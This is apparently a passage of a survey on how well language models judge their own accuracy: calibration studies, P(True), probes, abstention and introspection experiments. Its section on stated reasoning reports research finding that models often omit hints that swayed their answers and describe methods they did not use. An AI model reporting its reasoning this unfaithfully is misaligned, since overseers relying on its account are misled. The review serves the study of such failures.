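Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Most of their experiments used models without post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters matched how often those letters were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size but depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration fell sharply, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

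The models were worse at judging answers they had generated themselves. A model tends to generate answers that it gives a high probability, so it is likely to rate its own errors as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding 20 marked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model five of its samples helped more with short answers than with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right substantially more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size.

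Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to describe their own behaviour accurately, calls this question-conditioned calibration. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The model therefore learned to predict its share of right answers, which isn't quite the same as knowledge. For example, a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 could pick at random and be right about three times out of four without knowing which numbers are composite.

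These predictions worked well on new trivia questions but often carried over poorly to other tasks:

| Task | AUROC after training on trivia only | AUROC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Arithmetic is the exception, possibly because the size of the numbers shows how hard a sum is. On story completion, the model trained on trivia gave low predictions for nearly every question. The last row is the best test of transfer, since neither training set contained word problems. Training on more tasks helped with these too, but it made a mostly underconfident model overconfident.

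### Does a second look help?

P(True) requires an additional call, so it is worth using only if it predicts correctness better than the likelihoods from the first call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared the two in five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge (difficult science questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions).

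On the science questions, asking Qwen-7B in a second call whether its answer was true, a method called P(True), predicted correctness much better than average likelihood did. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886, while average likelihood had 0.555, barely above chance. If at most 10% of the answers it gives may be wrong, the model could answer 46% of the questions using P(True) and fewer than 1% using average likelihood. But it could answer 33% using summed likelihood, which needs no second call.

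On TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.667, better than average likelihood but worse than summed likelihood (0.742). For an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, P(True) was no better than chance. For TinyLlama, the smallest model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.363, so abstaining on answers with a low P(True) would have discarded right answers more readily than wrong ones. Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is fragile but fail to detect that a fluent answer is false. The two tests differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

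The near-chance results for P(True) on questions about tables come from *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, which also tested the other methods. GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 99.5%, but only 76% of its answers were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.52, compared with 0.81 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51.

That comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods rated different sets of answers: 66% were right in one run and 75% in the other. On a harder set of table questions, where accuracy was the same for both methods, Gemini's AUROC was 0.76 for stated confidence and 0.42 for P(True), so a wrong answer got a higher P(True) than a right one more often than not. GPT-4o's AUROC for P(True) was 0.77 on the same questions, so the method doesn't always fail on tables.

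Agreement among five samples was more dependable. Its AUROC on the harder set was between 0.81 and 0.86 for the three models tested, whether or not the calculation used entropy. The paper also tested a variant in which the model receives the same table once in each of four file formats. Confidence is the share of formats that lead to the most common answer. More than 85% of the answers were right when all four formats agreed, compared with less than 40% when fewer than three did. This variant needs four calls per question, while P(True) needs two.

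### Does it take a large model?

Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better at self-assessment. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, conclude that size matters little. They tested five models with nine scoring methods on misconceptions (TruthfulQA), general academic questions (MMLU) and medical entrance examinations (MedMCQA). Their table allows a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Ministral-3B, a model with only 3 billion parameters:

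| | Misconceptions | Academic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GPT-4.1 | 65% | 56% | 42% |
| Accuracy, Ministral-3B | 36% | 35% | 20% |
| AUROC of P(True), GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of P(True), Ministral-3B | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Best AUROC of nine methods, GPT-4.1 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Best AUROC of nine methods, Ministral-3B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The paper's main conclusion relies on the best of the nine methods for each model and test. This overstates how well both models do, because the best method is known only after seeing the results and differs between the models on every test. With P(True) alone, GPT-4.1 was clearly better on misconceptions, while Ministral was slightly better on the other two tests.

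AUROC is also hard to compare across models because each model rates its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers are easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model judging them. A small model may therefore match a large one's AUROC because its answers are easier to judge. Good self-assessment is also of limited use in a small model that knows little. Only one in five of Ministral's medical answers was right, so even a perfect judge would have to reject the rest.

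Larger models weren't consistently better in Phalod's results either. On the science questions, the AUROC of P(True) was 0.77 for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.89 for the one with 7 billion. The DeepSeek model, which is slightly larger than the 7-billion Qwen model, scored 0.46.

### Does better discrimination mean worse calibration?

*Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* tested eleven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which chose between two of its own solutions and stated its confidence. The paper scored how confidently each model could sort problems of different types, first without restrictions and then requiring confidence to match the success rate. The results suggest a trade-off between the unrestricted score and calibration. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and s1.1-7B did well on the unrestricted score, while JiuZhang3.0-7B had the best calibration.

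*Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern on 500 other maths problems. JiuZhang3.0-7B again had the lowest calibration error (0.169), but other models had the highest unrestricted scores. Ten of the eleven models got zero on the strictest version of the score.

This trade-off is not mathematically necessary, although *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* describes it as fundamental. A system that gives every right answer a confidence of 100% and every wrong answer 0% is perfect in both respects. The pattern may partly reflect the measure, which gives confident models higher scores, and a small model that is often wrong can easily be too confident.

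As with systems A and B, poor calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination. On the table questions, researchers reduced Llama-3.3-70B's expected calibration error from 0.315 to about 0.03 by using marked answers to adjust its stated confidence. This adjustment left its AUROC at 0.518. The AUROC rose to 0.62 only when they added information missing from the stated confidence, such as table size and question complexity.

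### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is due to the prompt, since a few words can make a method that works on one test fail on another. Phalod reworded the P(True) question as an instruction to audit the answer, which raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 on TruthfulQA but barely changed it on the science questions.

In *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) had several models answer questions about images and kept the answer with the highest confidence. They tested 34 ways to measure confidence on 24 groups of models and 20 sets of questions. Usually at least one measure let a group beat its best member, but a measure that worked for one group or set of questions could make results worse for another. Even asking the models to be brief changed how well the measures worked.

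The studies also differ in post-training. Kadavath and colleagues mostly tested models without it, whereas most later studies tested chat models. *Position* notes that training with rewards can make calibration worse. Training methods may also help explain why Qwen-7B and the DeepSeek model differ so much despite their similar size.

AUROC depends on the mix of questions in the test. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard questions right, and it gives every easy question the same high confidence and every hard question the same low confidence. Its AUROC is 0.90 on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 0.5 on the easy questions alone, where its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A test with a wide range of difficulty can therefore make a model look much better at self-assessment than a test with a narrow range.

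### Leading models since 2025

One test provides calibration figures for leading models over more than a year. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (2025) introduced a set of 2,500 difficult questions by subject experts, mostly at the limits of academic knowledge. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, and another model compares the answer with the key. The calibration error on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy,

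$$\sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b)^2},$$

which counts large gaps more heavily than expected calibration error does.

When the test appeared, all the models had accuracies below 10% and calibration errors above 80 percentage points. The error has fallen since then, partly because accuracy has risen. A model that always states 100% confidence has an error roughly equal to its share of wrong answers, so its error falls whenever it gets more answers right, even if it is no better at recognising its mistakes. The last column of the following table gives the error for such a model. The figures for 2026 are Scale AI's results of 1 May, which the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces. University of Sydney (2026) identifies the leading model of August 2025 as GPT-5.

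| Model | Results from | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44% | 38 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 41% | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46% | 51 | 54 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24% | 67 | 76 |

GPT-5.4 Pro has a much lower error than GPT-5, but both have about two-thirds of the error they would have if they always stated 100% confidence. By this comparison, nearly all of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of these models but did hardly better than if it had always claimed certainty. A less accurate model on the August 2025 leaderboard had an error of 34, lower than any 2026 figure in the table.

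The test probably exaggerates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted a question for review only if several leading models failed it, which favours questions on which models are confidently wrong. The answer key also contains mistakes. FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, according to an earlier copy of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

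*HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the questions and answers and tested the models again. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. The faulty questions had made the model look worse, but most of its overconfidence remained. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new release of HLE-Rolling, a version that its organisers keep correcting, for use once models reach the highest score that errors in the original set allow.

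The same model can be either overconfident or nearly calibrated, depending on the task. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on questions they had to answer from evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried in other material.

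In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. This doesn't prove calibration, because overconfidence on some portraits can cancel underconfidence on others, but it does rule out, for this task, the general overconfidence that the same model showed when answering questions. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the June 2026 models, had an average stated confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time. Discrimination also improved, as the largest difference between a model's average confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones rose from 7.8 points among the June models to 12.4 among the July models.

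Models can also be underconfident when questions are easy for them, as GPT-6 Luna was on the rheumatology examination. If stated confidence stays high on every test while accuracy varies from 25% to 98%, a model will look badly calibrated on hard tests and quite well calibrated on easy ones.

Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, so expressing doubt doesn't improve a model's rank. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead ranks them by Brier score, which penalizes a wrong answer by 0.90 at a stated confidence of 95% but only 0.30 at 55%. In a test of 15 models on 200 unpublished questions, the most accurate model did not have the best Brier score. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating the correct odds of being right. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better. Two models beat the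 human tester, but one tester is weak evidence about people in general.

### Agents that predict and report their own success

When an agent assesses itself before a task, it has no answer to examine and must predict how its work will go. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tested this with conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. A leading model estimated its chance of resolving each conjecture and then tried to do so. For the 87 conjectures that were still open and properly stated, its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

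| Forecast | Conjectures | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The forecasts were still useful for deciding what to attempt, with an AUROC of 0.71. Trying only the 26 conjectures with forecasts of at least 70% would have produced six of the nine proofs with less than a third of the attempts. These numbers are rough because there were only nine successes. According to the paper, the model often mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. A reduction derives the conjecture from another claim, which must still be proved and can be as hard as the original problem.

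During and after a task, an agent can base its confidence on what has happened so far. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded the confidence that agents stated with each action in long tasks. The agents completed 31% of the tasks successfully, but their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, still more than twice their success rate.

The expected calibration error was 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at the end. Each figure equals average confidence minus the success rate, which is possible only if the agents were not underconfident in any confidence bin. Users should therefore discount the agents' reported confidence at every level.

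*Last Step Matters* found that an agent's confidence early in a task is a poor predictor of failure. Confidence is more informative once the work is finished, but an earlier warning would be more useful because the user could stop the agent before it wasted time or did damage. A user who relies on early confidence will let many failing runs continue.

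## What does a model's confidence measure?

A model's confidence can help predict whether an answer is right without measuring truth itself. It may reflect how familiar the topic is or how consistently the model gives the same answer. Models tend to be right about familiar topics and about answers they give every time, so researchers can distinguish truth from familiarity or consistency only where they differ, especially when a model confidently repeats a false answer.

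### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a factual multiple-choice question right. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the researchers could calculate accuracy and output consistency exactly from the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$ that a model gives to the $M$ options. Accuracy on a question is the probability of the right option. Output consistency is $1 - H/\log M$, where $H$ is the entropy of these probabilities rather than of the shares of sampled answers, as in semantic entropy.

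Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. Its output consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than the training questions. Yax and colleagues obtained the predictions with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as correctness from a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). They trained the probe together with a small set of parameters added to the model.

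Before training, the accuracy that the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their true accuracy on the test questions (0.04). After training, a probe's estimates of accuracy had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from using a probe instead of stated numbers. An untrained probe couldn't serve as a baseline because its output is arbitrary.

The average hides a difference between subjects, which is clear in the results for one model, Qwen3.5-9B:

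| Trained and tested on | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with output consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, confidence was high where the model consistently picked the right option, but also on many questions where it consistently picked the same wrong one. Confidence never fell below 25%, although true accuracy was often lower. One would expect this if confidence depended only on how consistent the model's answers were, because the least consistent model would guess at random among the four options and be right 25% of the time.

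When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on science and medicine. The arithmetic test was much closer to the training data, since the difficulty of its sums fell between the levels used in training. Across all test questions, confidence followed output consistency more closely, and accuracy less, the further a question was from the nearest training questions.

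Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how well it does on questions similar to its training data, much as an outside observer could, and that on other questions it relies on how concentrated its own answers are, which it can assess for any question. A probe in the middle of the network still tracked output consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy, so it doesn't simply copy output consistency from the final probabilities.

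A model that keeps repeating a wrong answer has high output consistency, so training based on consistency leaves the error undetected. Similar questions with answers marked right or wrong could reveal such errors, but on a new topic the model has none to learn from. Yax and colleagues tested only small models that answered without reasoning, so larger models or models that reason may have other signals to use.

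### Errors that look like knowledge

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains how a false answer can look like knowledge in a model's internal states. The name Barack Obama often appears near "Chicago", where he spent much of his career. A model that relies on this association will answer some questions about him correctly, but it may also give his birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu.

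To identify such errors in LLaMA-3-8B, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model predicts the answer. They attributed an error to an association with the name if blocking changed the model's answer probabilities more than it did on average for right answers. They found 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others, in which the model was closer to making something up.

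Existing detection methods separated made-up answers from correct ones well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors based on associations, the AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.69. These errors accounted for 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular. So the errors that are hardest to detect are more common for the subjects people probably ask about most.

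The sorting method partly guarantees that association-based errors resemble right answers, because it selects errors that depend strongly on the name. But Cheang and colleagues found the same resemblance when they altered parts of the computation they had not used for sorting.

### What probes recover

A probe can nonetheless find some errors that a model's words do not reveal. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) describes the usual method for computer programs, which works the same way for other answers:

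1. Have the model judge many proposed programs, and run tests to find out which ones are correct.
2. For each program, record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, at the last token before the verdict.
3. Find weights $w$ and a constant $b$ for which $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, is close to 1 for correct programs and close to 0 for incorrect ones.
4. Test the probe on problems that were not in the training data.

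The model's own parameters stay the same throughout, so the marks teach the probe and not the model.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model detected wrong solutions to maths problems with an AUROC of about 0.95. Marked solutions to 20 problems were enough to train it. In one case the model answered 7,800 when the right answer was 1,820, and the probe gave the solution an error score of 0.93. The paper describes such cases as the model knowing that it is wrong without saying so.

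The probe shows only that activations differ between right and wrong solutions. The model might not use this difference, and the paper's title calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". The probe also transferred poorly to multiple-choice science questions, where its AUROC was 0.54 to 0.55, barely above chance, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probes trained on those questions.

Probes can predict whether a model will succeed before it writes anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. But prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe may rely partly on longer problems being harder. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe did worse than a simple rule based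 on length in all 20 runs. A probe's high AUROC therefore means little without a comparison to predictions based on length alone.

Long reasoning makes it harder to predict from the prompt whether a model will succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 for an open OpenAI model set to reason at length. A non-linear probe reached 0.76 on the same task but did worse than the linear probe on a related task.

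### Is there a direction for truth?

The weights $w$ of a linear probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that three small models represented truth differently across tasks, so a single "truth direction" was not enough to check every answer. Probes generally failed on new tasks because the directions for different tasks were at right angles to each other, meaning that a score along one carries no information about a score along another.

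*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Probes trained on simple true and false statements generalized well to question answering, though the paper disputes the common assumption that every model has a truth direction.

Researchers may disagree partly because they probe different layers and use different prompts. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. Instructing the model to evaluate correctness changed the directions and how well they generalized. A probe that works on one layer with one prompt can therefore fail on a different layer or prompt, even in the same model.

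### Known and unknown names

A model's familiarity with a subject is easier to detect in its activations than the truth of what it says. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, to look for features that were active for one group but not the other.

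Some features distinguished known from unknown entities across all four types. One was active for "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another for the real versions. Strongly increasing the "unknown" feature in the smaller chat model made it decline nearly every question about unknown entities and even refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Increasing the "known" feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist.

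These results suggest that the model uses the features to decide whether to answer. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) reproduced the results but came to a different conclusion. In the original experiment, the added vector was about twice as large as the activations themselves. When Che and Li instead set the "unknown" feature to values that it takes on ordinary questions, abstention barely changed. Copying the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matched questions about known ones reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference in abstention. The test can detect real effects, since it found one for a direction that controls a different kind of refusal.

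The "unknown" feature thus detects unfamiliar names well, and a large enough change to it can force a refusal, but it probably plays a small part in the model's ordinary decisions. Che and Li tested broader directions, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities. In a Llama model, copying in the value for unknown entities strongly affected abstention, but removing it had a weak effect. In Gemma, the pattern was roughly the reverse.

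Even a perfect familiarity detector would not detect false claims. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a family of Polish language models, warns against using its familiarity signal to find false statements about well-known entities. The signal also gives similar scores to obscure and invented people. According to *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a system that declined to answer whenever a name was unfamiliar would therefore serve users worse when they ask about less famous people.

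Models can also be wrong when they report in words that something is familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of invented names.

### Does confidence cause abstention?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option to abstain.

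GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, and its likelihood of answering rose gradually with confidence.

This implicit threshold depends on the instructions, which recommended caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer (all of them had one). The four models' abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%, and the researchers excluded a fifth model because it abstained only 4% of the time. Telling a model which threshold to use did not control its abstention precisely. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when it was 80% confident and had been told to use a threshold of only 46%.

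To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3. They compared questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining with questions on which the difference was small. They subtracted the average activations for one group from those for the other, then added the resulting vector to the activations on new questions or subtracted it from them. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of questions. This rose to 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The vectors were at most about 6% as large as the activations, so Che and Li's objection to very large changes applies less here.

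The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is less informative than it looks, because Gemma always chose the most probable option, so shifting probability away from abstaining is nearly the same thing as abstaining less. The vector also came from a comparison that included the probability of abstaining, so it may contain a general tendency to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

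The experiment shows that an internal signal related to confidence can change whether the model answers, but it doesn't show that this signal is a good guide to the truth. Under the strongest push towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest push towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers were right, so the answers it had withheld were only slightly less accurate than those it had given. Activations just before the answer also predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

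Models may fail to abstain when they should, even if they are given the option. In *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues removed the correct answer from medical multiple-choice questions and added the option "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, although every other option was wrong.

### Stated confidence and commitment

A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), asked eight models to answer questions and state their confidence. The models learned only afterwards that they could either commit to the answer, so that a user would see it, or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The difference was about as large for models that reason before answering.

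This gap alone proves little, because if a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below some threshold, that confidence would predict abstention perfectly even if it was simply an inaccurate estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the four models that did not reason, what remained still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). So stated confidence contains something that affects the model's decision to abstain but is unrelated to correctness.

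The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence for its answer. That assumption is less plausible for reasoning models, because in four of seven comparisons their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. A probe for whether the model would later abstain had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe for correctness. The two probes' directions were almost exactly at right angles. He then built a vector from the difference between answers with high and low stated confidence, removing the part it shared with token probabilities. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low confidence along this vector made it abstain more often. Because the vector came from activations recorded before abstention was an option,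 this result avoids one weakness of the Gemma 3 experiment.

A model's stated confidence therefore partly reflects how likely the model is to keep its answer. That can be useful to know, but a user would be wrong to read "95% confident" as a 95% chance that the answer is right.

### Planting a state and asking about it

Kumaran's results raise the question of whether models can report their internal states. Such reports are hard to check because researchers usually don't know what state a model is in. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic got around this by creating the state himself. He recorded the activations that correspond to a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked it whether it noticed an injected thought.

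Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time at the layer and strength that worked best. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected any of its visible text, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own output. False alarms were very rare. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal state at least some of the time, but they missed too many planted concepts to be reliable.

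Lindsey also put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he first added the activations for "bread" to an earlier part of the conversation, the model more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. The model thus used its earlier activations to judge its own output, and changing them was enough to make the judgement wrong.

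Noticing a planted concept is much easier to define than noticing an error. Even a model that reported all of its internal states perfectly would describe a firmly held false belief as a firm belief.

### Does the stated reasoning match what produced the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and readers may use it to judge how far to trust the answer. This works only if the reasoning mentions whatever influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

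On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left it out was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions did not happen to save space. These models date from early 2025, and the percentages may differ for newer ones.

A model can also describe a method it did not use. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

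How much this matters depends on what the written reasoning is for. A reader can check each step of a complete mathematical proof, regardless of how the model arrived at it. But if the answer depends on a judgement, such as which diagnosis best fits a set of symptoms, the text may leave out the hint or association that decided the answer, and checking it would not reveal the omission.

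## Can a model find and correct errors in its own reasoning?

In principle, a model can check its own completed reasoning step by step, just as a reader can. Correcting the reasoning takes three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error and repairing it. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, which gives 398. Since 24 is a multiple of three, the product must be too, but 398 is not. This check shows that the answer is wrong but not which step is wrong. To fix the answer, the model also has to find the faulty step, 17 × 4, and replace 58 with 68, which makes the total 408.

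### When revision and filtering help

Suppose a share $a$ of a model's first answers is right. The model then reviews every answer, repairing a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoiling a share $h$ of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,h.$$

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly and revision fixes 20% of its wrong answers, the fixes add four percentage points to its accuracy. Revision then does more harm than good if it spoils more than 5% of the right answers. This threshold is lower for more accurate models because they have fewer wrong answers to fix and more right answers to spoil. At 95% accuracy and the same repair rate, it is about 1%.

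A model can limit the damage by revising only the answers it doubts. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, extend the formula to this case. If the model flags a share $t$ of its wrong answers and a share $f$ of its right ones, the change is

$$(1-a)\,t\,r - a\,f\,h.$$

If the spoiling rate in the example above is 10%, revising every answer lowers accuracy by four points. Revising only flagged answers raises it by 0.8 points if the model flags 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. The gain can be smaller even when the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones well. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, a model had an accuracy of 74%, repaired 28% of its wrong answers and spoiled 96% of its right ones. With a confidence signal whose AUROC was 0.80, the best possible gain was about 0.3 points.

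Filtering avoids the risk of spoiling answers because the model only accepts or rejects them. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and a verifier (here the same model) accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = 75\%.$$

However, the verifier rejects 36% of all answers, and a third of the rejected answers are right. If a verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, accuracy among accepted answers stays at 60%, however strict the verifier is.

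Repeating the check can help a lot if the repeats are independent. If an answer had to pass five independent checks, accuracy among accepted answers would be about 98%, although only 20% of answers would pass. But a model that overlooks an error once may well overlook it again. If it accepted exactly the same answers every time, five checks would be no better than one.

### Where checking is easier than solving

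The generation–verification gap is how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its own outputs, which is 15 points in the example. People also use the term more loosely for the difference in difficulty between finding an answer and checking it.

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. But checking an answer to a factual question, such as who the third US president was, takes the same knowledge as answering it. A model that wrongly answers "Monroe" will probably accept that answer when checking it, because the same error affects both steps.

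*Mind the Gap* (Yuda Song and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap and found almost none on trivia questions. On sudoku, only the most capable models had a clear gap, because a model still has to do the easy check correctly. Phalod's results broadly fit this pattern, since P(True) was generally more reliable on science questions than on misconceptions.

Mathematical proofs should be easier to check than to find, since all the steps are on the page. But one invalid step makes a proof invalid, so the verifier has to examine every step and notice what is missing. If a step relies on a published theorem, the verifier has to know or look up what the theorem states.

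### Early experiments and their flaw

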